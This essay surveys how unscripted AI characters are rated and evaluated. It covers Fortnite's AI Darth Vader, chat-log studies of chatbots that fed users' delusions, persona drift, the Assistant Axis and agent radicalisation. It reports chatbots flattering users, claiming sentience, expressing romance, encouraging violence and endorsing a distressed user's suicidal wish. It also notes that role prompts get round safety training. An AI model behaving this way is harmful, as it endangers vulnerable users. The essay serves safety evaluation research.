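In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to the video game *Fortnite*. Kotaku reported that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, ElevenLabs software voiced them, and children under 13 were supposed to need a parent's permission to talk to him. Players soon got him to swear. In one clip he repeated a streamer's swear words while scolding her for them. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* also describes a clip in which he appeared to say an anti-gay slur. Epic changed the character immediately and said the swearing "shouldn't happen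 again".

ESRB's *Fortnite Battle Royale* page lists a Teen rating for crude humour, lyrics and violence, with a notice that users interact. The notice covers what other players say, but Darth Vader's AI-generated lines came from neither a player nor Epic's writers. A few swear words may not exceed the rating, because IARC's published definition of Teen allows infrequent strong language. But no single frequency describes the game, because one child may hear no swearing while another spends an hour trying to make Vader swear.

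Disclosure fails here for a simple reason. The ESRB can punish a publisher that hides a scene, but Epic couldn't have filmed a reply that its character had not yet given. Playing the game first would help only a little. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is unacceptable, and that examiners hear 1,000 replies before release. Their chance of hearing a bad one is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

If a million players then hear 20 replies each, they will hear about 200 bad ones in total. Examiners who try to provoke the character will find more bad replies, as players did with Vader. But they would have to repeat the work whenever the developer changed the model or its instructions. A short test also can't reveal a companion that becomes vindictive only in the fourth hour.

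Rating bodies have published little about unscripted characters. The closest thing to a rule is PEGI's parental guidance icon, which replaces an age rating on apps without "predefined content that can be classified beforehand". IARC's explanation of the icon is aimed at streaming services, where the user picks from films that already exist. The icon would be accurate on a game with an unscripted character, but it would give a parent very little information.

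Apple, which runs its own ratings, reminds developers to count AI assistants and chatbots when they describe an app's content, according to App Developer Magazine's *Apple age rating update*. The German law firm Härting warns that unsuitable behaviour by an AI character could raise a game's rating from the USK, Germany's games rating body. A lawyer writing for Chambers, a legal publisher, argues that the EU's AI Act will require some games to tell players that a character is AI, depending partly on who actually plays the games. Telling children that a character such as Vader is AI would not prevent them from hearing it swear.

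The USK has dealt with a similar problem on platforms where players build games for one another. In January 2025, it reviewed almost 20 of these platforms and raised the ratings of about half, including Roblox, which it raised to 16 (Kleffmann, 2025, *USK Reviews and Changes Age Ratings of Game Creator Platforms*). It cited both the content that users were making and the platforms' weak safeguards, and did not need to play every game on Roblox to reach its decision.

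A board could rate an unscripted character in the same way, by what it is allowed to discuss, whether it remembers earlier sessions, whether it is moderated during play, how players report it and whether a parent has to switch it on. PEGI already gives an 18 to games with unrestricted communication, without reading any conversations. A developer that built in strong protections could earn a lower rating, although experience with in-game spending suggests that few would do so. Germany has offered a lower rating to games that keep spending switched off by default, and in two years the USK has seen one game that does.

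## Chat logs from people who became delusional

A chatbot conversation can leave a complete record, although it has no script for a ratings board to read in advance. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and journalists had already covered some of the cases. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. At 20 seconds a message, reading them once would take almost 2,200 hours.

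One of the 19 died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Others were deluded for weeks, which badly damaged their relationships and careers. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so the logs are better evidence of how harm develops over months than of how current chatbots behave.

### A work with two authors

The user and the chatbot write these logs together, and much of what they write may be fiction. One participant was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. Another wrote stories about cosmology, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually identified it with a mystical being from the texts. A love letter may be a scene for the screenplay in the first week and a declaration that the user believes two months later, and a reader can tell which it is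 only from the rest of the log.

Moore and colleagues therefore kept the messages in order and studied them at three levels: the message, the conversation, and everything one person had submitted. This was much like the television researchers' use of acts, scenes and programmes. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit a message or request a new reply, so the researchers had to choose one path through each tree to put the messages in order.

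The researchers wrote a short account of what went wrong for each of the 19 people. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the chatbot was sentient. These accounts are the closest the study comes to evaluating a whole work. The other findings come from labelling messages and counting the labels.

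The logs are uneven. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, while the longest had 5,067. One person contributed 31% of all the messages, and five people contributed one conversation each.

### Twenty-eight codes

The researchers defined 28 codes, or labels for particular behaviours. Eighteen apply to chatbot messages and ten to user messages. They cover sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), delusion, relationships, mental health and harm. A judge model received one message, the three messages before it and the definition of one code. It returned a reason, supporting quotations and a score from 0 to 10. The code counted as present if the score reached a cut-off, which was 7 for some codes and 9 for others. Judging every message on every relevant code takes more than five million judgments.

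Three earlier messages are enough to interpret a reply like "yes, exactly", but not to reveal that the user and chatbot agreed on a role-play 400 messages ago. Some definitions, such as the one for delusional thinking, exclude fiction. But the two for romantic interest include role-play between user and chatbot, so an acted love scene counts. The researchers revised their instructions many times to separate role-play from sincere statements, but the judge model still made mistakes.

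To measure these mistakes, they took 20 messages for each code, ten that the judge model had flagged and ten at random, for a total of 560. Three of the researchers judged each message without seeing the model's verdict. The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of them, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

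The model flagged 299 of the 560 messages and the human majority flagged 191. Two judges who flagged at those rates at random would agree 0.534 × 0.341 + 0.466 × 0.659 ≈ 48.9% of the time, so

κ = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57.

The published value is 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the human raters. The model therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. (The comparison flatters the model a little, because a majority of three is steadier than any one rater.)

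The judge model erred toward flagging too much, which kappa does not show. It flagged 49 of the 280 random messages, while the human majority flagged 25. If the rest of the logs are similar, the model's counts are on average about twice what people would have counted. Reliability also varied by code. People confirmed 13 of 14 flags for a chatbot claiming sentience and 11 of 12 for a chatbot expressing romantic interest, but only 4 of 13 for a chatbot telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance. The paper's figure for that last behaviour, 37.5% of chatbot messages, is probably much too high, while the results on romance and sentience are more reliable.

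Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removed false alarms but could not recover messages that the model had missed. Checking a small random sample of unflagged user messages would not have helped much either. Even if a sample of 300 had contained no suicidal or violent thoughts, the model could still have missed up to about 1,800 such messages, by the rule of three.

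### From labels to findings

According to the labels, chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Both figures are averages that count each person equally. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of messages by this measure, but in more than 21% of all chatbot messages combined, because some of the heaviest users had many romantic exchanges. The lower figure better describes the average participant.

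The researchers also checked which codes tend to follow one another, since the rates don't depend on the order of the messages. They report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

These numbers are odds ratios, and reading them as probabilities gives impossible results. About 24% of all chatbot messages claimed or implied sentience. If messages were independent, the chance of at least one such claim in three messages would be

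1 − 0.76³ ≈ 0.56,

and 3.9 times that is more than 200%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 3.9 raises the probability from 56% to about 83%. For romantic interest, it rises from about 52% to 89%. The increases are still large, but both behaviours were already common.

The baseline comes from all 19 logs, but romance was concentrated in some of them. In a conversation that is romantic throughout, nearly every message is followed by another romantic one, whatever the user has just written. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the chatbot's response to a declaration of love from the fact that such declarations occur in romantic conversations.

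The third method was a regression on how much of the conversation remained after each message:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (share of conversation completed) + error.

The exponential of β₁ is how many times as long the remainder is, on average, after a message with the code as after one without it at the same relative position. The remainder was more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest from either side, and more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

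The regression shows that romantic messages occur more often in long conversations, but it can't establish that romance keeps people talking. Once the relative position of a message is fixed, a longer remainder means only that the whole conversation is longer. For example, 500 messages remain halfway through a conversation of 1,000, and 50 remain halfway through one of 100. Affection may prolong a conversation, a long conversation may give affection time to develop, or a lonely person may seek out both. The study also has no comparison group of people who had long, affectionate conversations and came to no harm.

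### Two figures for encouraging violence

The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence after users expressed violent thoughts. The main text says 17% of cases. A figure caption says 33.3%, and adds that chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7%. The tables can't be used to check either figure, because they count all encouraging messages, not only those sent after a user expressed violent thoughts. The better figure is 33.3%, which the researchers repeat in their later summary. The 17% is probably the discouragement rate, reported by mistake as the encouragement rate.

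Both percentages are uncertain. People checked the users' violent messages but not the labels on the chatbots' replies, and in the validation test they confirmed only three of ten flags for encouraging violence. The flags may be more accurate directly after a violent message, where the context is clearer. The percentages may also depend heavily on a few conversations, because only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages.

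### Who keeps a delusion going

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels on the same 19 people's chat logs to test whether chatbots sustain delusions or merely echo them. Its statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier delusional message from the person or the chatbot influences the prediction, and that influence then fades.

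A statistical model in which chatbots influence users fitted the logs much better than one in which they don't. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but half of it faded within about half a turn. A chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted somewhat longer. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages had a half-life of about two and a half of its turns, and its accumulated effect was on average almost three times as large as any other. Since a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one, a delusional reply can help to produce another.

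Some of this may happen simply because a conversation about an imaginary branch of physics tends to stay on that topic, so delusional messages cluster anyway. The labelling could add to the clustering, because the judge model read the preceding messages and could misinterpret several neighbouring ones for the same reason. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as error-free.

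They also explain why prediction over time doesn't prove cause. Someone who has stopped sleeping may write more and more delusional messages for a week, regardless of the replies. The chatbot's messages would still come before many of them and help to predict them. An experiment could separate the two, but deliberately provoking delusions in people would be unethical. (The labels also describe only what the chatbot wrote, and measuring change inside the model takes other methods.)

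### Replaying the logs to newer models

Researchers can experiment on the chatbot instead. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people, averaging about 19 messages each, and had newer models write the reply at each point. A judge model then checked the replies for 16 of the harmful or protective behaviours.

The average rate for the delusional codes was 86.2% in the original conversations, 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again, and 15.6% when GPT-5.4 did. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, so the first drop mostly doesn't reflect a better model. The researchers had chosen these parts of the conversations because the replies were harmful, so a second attempt would usually be milder. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories from other conversations that the replay lacks. Progress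 since GPT-4o is therefore better measured by the drop from 50.3% to 15.6%, which is still substantial.

The experiment also tested length directly by adding 350 earlier messages, which raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is better evidence about length than the logs, because the researchers controlled how much of the conversation the model received. But only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so some of the rise may come from harder cases.

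The replay never uses a new model's reply to continue the conversation. When the model answers message 300, all the earlier replies are the original chatbot's, even if the new model's own reply to message 10 would have led to a safer conversation. The test therefore measures how well a model behaves in a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not how often it would let one go wrong.

### When turn scores are enough

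In one large test, judging messages separately lost little compared with judging whole conversations. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. The simulated users talked to nine chatbots in 810 conversations of at most ten turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. Judge models scored every turn separately and every conversation as a whole. The average turn score and the whole-conversation score had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

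The clinical validation was strongest for single turns. The judge model's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with those of 27 doctors, while the correlation between two doctors rating the same turn was 0.41. One psychiatrist on the research team checked the judge's scores for whole conversations by scoring a third of them, and agreed well with the judge.

Turn scores probably work well here because the conversations are short and stick to one subject. The simulated user has the same vulnerability and aim throughout, with no months of work on a screenplay beforehand, so nearly every turn contains most of what a judge needs to know. The chatbots also differed greatly. On a scale from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and the next best model 3.02. Almost any scoring method would rate a uniformly safe chatbot as less harmful than a reckless one,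 which alone raises the correlation.

The longer a conversation is, the less its average score reflects a single bad reply. In a ten-turn conversation where one reply scores 10 and the others score 1, the average is 1.9. In a conversation of 2,500 turns, about the length of the longest in the logs, one such reply gives an average of 1.004. A judge that reads the whole conversation should treat that reply as serious in both cases, if it detects it.

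Weilnhammer and colleagues also acknowledge that their turn scores leave out the earlier conversation, so they can't use them to show how context changes the meaning of an exchange. Rescoring each turn together with everything before it would help, but the amount of text to read would grow much faster than the conversation, as it does for the session monitor that checks picture stories.

Order mattered even in these short chats. Scores rose as conversations went on, but some conversations escalated gradually while others recovered, and both kinds can have the same average. In an experiment that would be unethical with real users, the researchers also took roughly 500 conversations, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Replies over the next five turns were about 0.4 points less concerning. This supports the finding by Mehta and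 colleagues that a chatbot's earlier messages shape its later ones, although here another model played the user.

### OpenAI's tests of long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates the same safeguards.

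Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations. The conversations were based on real scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail. The report doesn't give their number or length, or say whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it refers to replies and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 dangerous requests has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of having no failures.

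The accompanying chart covers requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, where a bad answer is fairly easy to recognise. It is harder to judge whether a sympathetic reply feeds a delusion. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives results for conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, but the model must have failed at least a third of the suicide and self-harm tests before the update, because a rate above 67% can't grow by half without exceeding 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points,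 the model failed at least half. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 95%, because the tests were different and OpenAI designed the new ones to be difficult.

Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluating single sessions misses harms such as growing reliance and entrenched beliefs, which build up through many small nudges. In the logs, one user had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. A check that looked at each conversation separately would have missed how the personality developed.

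OpenAI addresses this with safety summaries, which are short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. This resembles judging a novel from chapter summaries, except that the dangers to look for are chosen in advance. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but OpenAI again did not give the starting rates.

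As of May 2026, the work on safety summaries covered only suicide and violence. One of the 19 people in the logs began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A safety summary might record nothing about such a user unless they also mentioned suicide or violence.

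## AI characters that drift or radicalise during a conversation

A researcher can't tell from a chat log alone whether a character changed. For example, a game companion might commiserate with a player over a lost match in the first hour and propose finding the rival captain's home in the fourth. The companion may have changed, or the player may have spent the fourth hour asking for revenge and would have got the same answer in the first minute. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to hold something constant, such as the player's request.

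The most direct way is to ask the character the same questions at intervals. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked simulated advice-seekers about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again as it went on. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they measured drift as

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(first answer, answer at turn t).

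The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a character that keeps giving the same answer has a drift of 0.

Repeatedly asking a character about its views can change the conversation. If researchers ask a companion every ten minutes whether violence is acceptable, they introduce violence as a new topic. They can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation, which they then delete.

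Evaluators can measure drift by scoring the character's ordinary replies over time, without asking it extra questions. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), sarcastic characters became less hostile over 100 turns and cold characters became warmer. But the topic can also change, so a character may seem gentler only because the conversation has moved from politics to pets.

Evaluators can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and writes text. This doesn't rely on what the character says about itself, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can do it only with open models.

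### Finding the default assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a pattern in a model's activations that shows how far it has moved from the helpful assistant its makers trained it to be. They used three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and trickster. The researchers combined five instructions for each role with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers where the model had not taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also collected answers from each model in its ordinary character.

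Each average is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, and the roles lined up along it in much the same way in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end and evaluators and reviewers at the other, with the ordinary assistant close to the reviewers. They then defined the Assistant Axis by a simple subtraction:

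axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation across the roles.

Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a number that is high when the model behaves as the assistant and low when it behaves as something else.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour, rather than just correlating with it, by shifting the models' activations along it. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a shift away from the assistant end, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Shifting activations towards the assistant end made all three models give fewer harmful answers to prompts that use a role to get round safety training.

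### Where conversations drift

Lu and colleagues studied conversations in which other AI models played the users. They wrote five user profiles for each of four kinds of conversation and had a model generate 20 topics per profile, which made 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing help, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for each of the three models that played the user.

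Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before, so time alone doesn't explain this movement. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away.

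In one example, Qwen played an information broker who deals in insider tips. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. A conversation can still drift gradually, because each user message partly responds to what the model just wrote.

The result for coding needs a qualification, because a long coding session can make a model sound less like the standard assistant. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied a real coding session of 1,242 turns at 12 points and asked 23 models personal questions in the copies, such as which programming language they liked best. It compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler text of the same length, to rule out length alone as the cause of any difference. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much an answer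 sounds like the standard assistant, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. For example, a model that would otherwise deny having preferences might answer "Python".

This is consistent with the results of Lu and colleagues, who measured activations during the coding help itself and asked no personal questions afterwards. A stated taste for Python is also harmless. The change appeared by the first measurement and did not build up, and its size depends heavily on the judge. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed even on whether the average change was positive or negative. Newer models also vary widely, with Claude Opus 5 drifting by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

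### Distance from the assistant and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model that has left the assistant end is more likely to do harm. They paired each of the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 conversation openings, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The model's position after the opening correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation (the correlation squared).

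Much of the remaining variation in harm depends on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Replies from near the assistant end were very rarely harmful, while a distant character may be dangerous or merely poetic, so a reading near the assistant end is more informative.

These test conversations had only two turns, and an instruction set the role from the start, so they can't show how often slow drift in a therapy-like conversation ends in harm. Lu and colleagues describe individual cases of such drift. In one, Llama was cautious at first with a simulated user in distress but eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. These cases show that slow drift can end in harm, but not how often, because the researchers selected them.

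The axis also offers a way to intervene, called activation capping. If h is the activation, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. Suppose that the limit is 5. At position 7 the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 3 it is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the model back to 5. With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to role-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

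But one direction can't capture everything that may go wrong. *Social Priors* (2026) applied the same cap to a version of Qwen that further training had moved away from the assistant end, and the cap didn't change the model's endorsements of the claims under study. The three models in the original study were also well behind the frontier, and none used step-by-step reasoning. To monitor a current model this way, a company would have to find the axis again and recheck its link to harm.

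### Characters that turn back into the assistant

An AI character in a game or interactive story usually starts out very different from the model's default assistant persona, because a developer has assigned it a role. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life and tastes, while others were series of everyday requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, including the beginning and the end, and asked the model the same test questions at each point.

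The characters' style, knowledge of their own background and consistency all declined over the conversation, and they declined faster with everyday requests than in interviews. Their answers to a personality test moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model with no role. The number of word patterns that distinguished the character from the plain model had fallen by 41% by the final round. No dialogue took up more than about 73% of a model's context window, so the instruction to be Lestat was still there, but it had less effect. Larger models kept up the role better, though they also lost some of it.

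As the models drifted out of character, they refused more unsafe requests. At the start, Gemma 3, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone as painfully as possible with advice on where to strike. After 102 rounds, it had largely stopped playing Lestat and refused to answer. A safety score would record this as an improvement, although nobody had made the character safer.

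Lu and colleagues saw the assistant drift into other characters, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw the reverse. These may well be opposite movements along the same line, though only Lu and colleagues measured activations. Practical requests pulled both Qwen's information broker and the fictional characters back towards the assistant, which is consistent with this. Drift therefore has a direction, and its size means little unless the direction is also given. For example, reverting to the assistant makes a murderous vampire less dangerous, but it can ruin a tutor whose role is to ask questions instead of giving answers.

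The direction of a character's drift can also depend on who else is speaking. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), models debated controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of one model debated, they tended to settle into that model's typical style, whatever the topic. When different models were paired, some had more influence than others. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. In a series with several AI characters, a hero could become more like the villain because a more influential model plays the villain.

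Some drift comes from how the software labels the dialogue. Luo and Laban found that AI speakers sometimes took over their partner's role, so that a person seeking advice began to give it. With an ordinary record of the dialogue, human annotators found this in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. It disappeared when the software relabelled each speaker's copy of the record to distinguish its own lines from its partner's. A developer whose character starts behaving like someone else should check the labels before concluding that the model is at fault.

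### A faithful villain is not a safe one

An obvious measure of a long role-play is fidelity, meaning how closely a character matches its description. The scoring guide in *DynSess* (2026) deducts points when a personality fades into "a generic AI tone" or when the character gives up its stance under provocation. By these criteria, the vampire Lestat would fail if he refused to discuss killing but do well if he described the most painful blow in elegant prose.

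Most models portray villains poorly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested models' portrayals of 800 characters. Scores started at 5 and fell with each inconsistency. The average was 3.21 for moral paragons and 2.62 for villains. It fell most, from 3.14 to 2.71, between flawed but good characters and merely selfish ones. Models had particular trouble portraying deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with open aggression. Yi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with safety training, which is plausible, but comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of training.

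Fidelity and safety need separate tests, and the safety test should concentrate on what the character does to the real person in the conversation. A villain who manipulates another character is good writing, but one who manipulates the player into handing over money is a safety failure, and both may get the same fidelity score. An evaluator therefore has to consider what raising a low fidelity score would permit before treating it as a fault to repair. Activation capping could stop the second villain but might also spoil the first, since capped Qwen accepted the role of information broker and then steered users towards ethical alternatives.

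Stories also need characters to change. Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* begins as a convict and becomes a benefactor, so a drift score based on his first answers would penalise him for reforming. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) tests whether a model can speak from the right stage of a character's development. For a planned story, evaluators should therefore compare Valjean in chapter 20 with what the plot requires of him at that point. An improvised story has no such plan, so somebody has to judge whether the change makes sense.

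### Agents exposed to an extreme influence

A character that radicalises during a conversation may change its views and its actions at different speeds. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after conversations about moral dilemmas and safety. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases and its choices of action in 40.6%. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed early, while actions changed more as the rounds went on. A short test might therefore detect a companion character's new opinion of a rival team but miss its later willingness to act on that opinion.

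*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studied escalation directly, using 3,309 AI agents with human profiles based on respondents to an American social survey. Each agent (the target) talked for 30 turns with a second agent (the influencer) instructed to make the target's belief more extreme. Both were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The influencer worked either on a belief the target already held to be important, which the researchers call resonance, or on a trivial one, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches, which they call persuasion.

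Every five turns the target filled in a questionnaire, which the researchers kept out of the conversation history. It had six measures:

| Measure | How the target answered |
|---|---|
| Importance of the belief | Five options, from not at all to extremely important |
| Hostility to opponents | Warmth towards supporters minus warmth towards opponents, each from 0 to 100 |
| Money | Amount it would pay each month to support the belief |
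| Time | Hours a week it would spend on the belief |
| Violent protest | Agreement, in five steps, that it would join a protest that might turn violent |
| War | Agreement, in five steps, that it would go to war for the belief |

In matched control conversations, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. These controls matter because talking alone may change answers. For example, support for violent protest at first fell in both the persuasion condition and its control, and a small gap opened only after about ten turns. Without the control, extremist persuasion would have seemed to reduce support at first.

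All six measures rose relative to the controls in the persuasion condition, and resonance had a stronger effect. To compare the two conditions at each measurement, the researchers calculated

Δ = (resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control).

If resonance raises importance by 1.0 point over its control and persuasion raises it by 0.4, then Δ is 0.6. The published Δ was positive from the beginning, and Seckin and colleagues attribute this to the target's stronger feelings about its important belief. But the control conversations were about the same belief, so subtracting them should have removed the effect of those feelings. Either the influencer's first turns had already had an effect, or the groups differed from the start.

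Another weakness is that the influencer's instructions contained some of the answers. They told it to feel 100 out of 100 towards supporters and 0 towards opponents, to spend 80 hours a week on the belief and to be willing to pay $10,000 a month. The neutral influencer was given 50, 50, zero hours and zero dollars. If the influencer mentioned these numbers, the target may have copied them into the questionnaire. The two questions about violence don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

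Seckin and colleagues checked whether targets were giving higher answers to everything. In the resonance condition, answers about a related belief also rose, while those about a trivial belief stayed low. They interpret this as influence spreading through a system of beliefs. In their published examples, however, the related belief is often close to a paraphrase of the original one. For example, one target believed that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health.

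Unexpectedly, the measures jumped early and then levelled off or fell under most of the eight tactics the researchers compared, including flattery and criticism of opponents. This is more like a model quickly adopting its partner's tone than the companion's gradual slide over four hours. The main effects recurred with a second small model, Qwen3 8B.

Seckin and colleagues note that their study measures only AI agents, and that radicalising human volunteers would be unethical. When an agent agrees to go to war over the benefits of retirement, it is only generating text, and nobody knows how its score would relate to a reader's or player's beliefs. The results are more relevant to an AI companion that talks to other agents, or to a generated world where dozens of characters influence one another.

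One simulation suggests that how far a group of AI characters drifts towards its extremists depends partly on the model. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) placed five agents with fixed extreme views among 104 who were discussing an election. On a seven-point scale, the average opinion moved towards the extremists by 2.8 to 2.9 points with three of the models, but by only 0.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are changes from the group's starting average, not differences from a group without extremists, so some of the movement might have happened anyway.

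### Coding the stages of a story

Evaluators can give a questionnaire to a character that can answer, but not to a finished film. For a film, they could borrow from staged models of radicalisation, which describe it as a progression, for example from a grievance through indoctrination to action. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales, 2026) used such a model to analyse 12,747 posts from an online support group for people who had lost someone to the QAnon conspiracy theory. It sorted what the posts described into conditions before the change, a trigger, and characteristics afterwards.

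Only 32.6% of the cases included both adopting conspiracy beliefs and damaging relationships. Doan and colleagues take this as a sign that radical opinion and radical behaviour are partly separate, although a relative writing a short post may have left one of them out. This low overlap is a good reason to score opinion and action on separate scales.

Suppose that opinion runs from 0 (no grievance) through 1 (a grievance) and 2 (blaming a whole group) to 3 (defending violence). Action runs from 0 (none) through 1 (joining in legally) and 2 (threats or other crimes) to 3 (violence). The film about the young man who slides into an extremist group might then look like this:

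| Scene | Phase | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| He loses his warehouse job and avoids his friends | Before | 0 | 0 |
| A former colleague takes him to a meeting, where he complains about his dismissal | Trigger | 1 | 1 |
| At a rally, he says that immigrants took his job | After | 2 | 1 |
| He paints a threat on a shop | After | 2 | 2 |
| He defends a planned attack but stays at home | After | 3 | 0 |

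The code for the young man's opinions rises by 3 from the first scene to the last and falls by 3 in the reversed film, though the average is 1.6 in both. The codes therefore preserve the order of the scenes, which is lost in a set of clip scores. They also show that a single scale would be misleading, because his opinions are most extreme when he does least.

Coders using the same codes would record a step when the game companion agrees that the rival team cheats, hours before the proposal to find the captain. It is harder to decide whether to intervene at that point, because many harmless fans think the other side cheats. Coders should also be free to leave a stage blank, because if they have to name a trigger they can't identify, they will invent one. Doan and colleagues found no identifiable trigger in 1,714 cases.

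### Showing radicalisation without promoting it

Almost every post in the relatives' support group describes someone becoming more extreme, so a program that flags escalation might flag thousands of them. But the relatives are describing losses, such as a mother who no longer visits or a husband they can't talk to, and few readers would mistake their posts for recruitment.

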